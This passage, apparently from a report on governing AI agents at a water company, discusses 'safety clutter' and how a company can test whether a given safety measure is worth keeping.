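In 2018, Drew Rae and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out for the sake of safety but that do not make the work safer. They say it builds up when companies duplicate work, apply a rule far beyond the danger it was meant for, or specify more detail than the danger warrants. The water company would do all three if it asked for the same risk assessment on three forms, required an agent that books meeting rooms to pass the pump agent's trial, and demanded a written reason for every 1% change in pump speed.

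Clutter does harm when it takes time away from useful work. Thomas notes that lists of required components tend to grow and seldom shrink. Australia's aviation regulator specified 15 components, and the country's rail regulations specified 29. Because budgets are limited, each addition may leave less effort for the components that matter, and nobody knows for certain which those are. Agents could make this worse, because a language model can produce in minutes a plausible 40-page risk assessment that somebody still has to read.

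A good reply to the objection is that removing a safety measure also carries a risk, and a manager who removes one before an accident will have a hard time explaining why. Thomas concludes that, on the precautionary principle, companies should keep their safety management systems despite the poor evidence. That does not justify keeping every part of them, so a company can ask which hazard each measure controls and what would get worse without it. If nobody can answer, the company can suspend the measure at one station for six months and compare blocked commands, unlogged closures and response times with those at a similar station that kept it.
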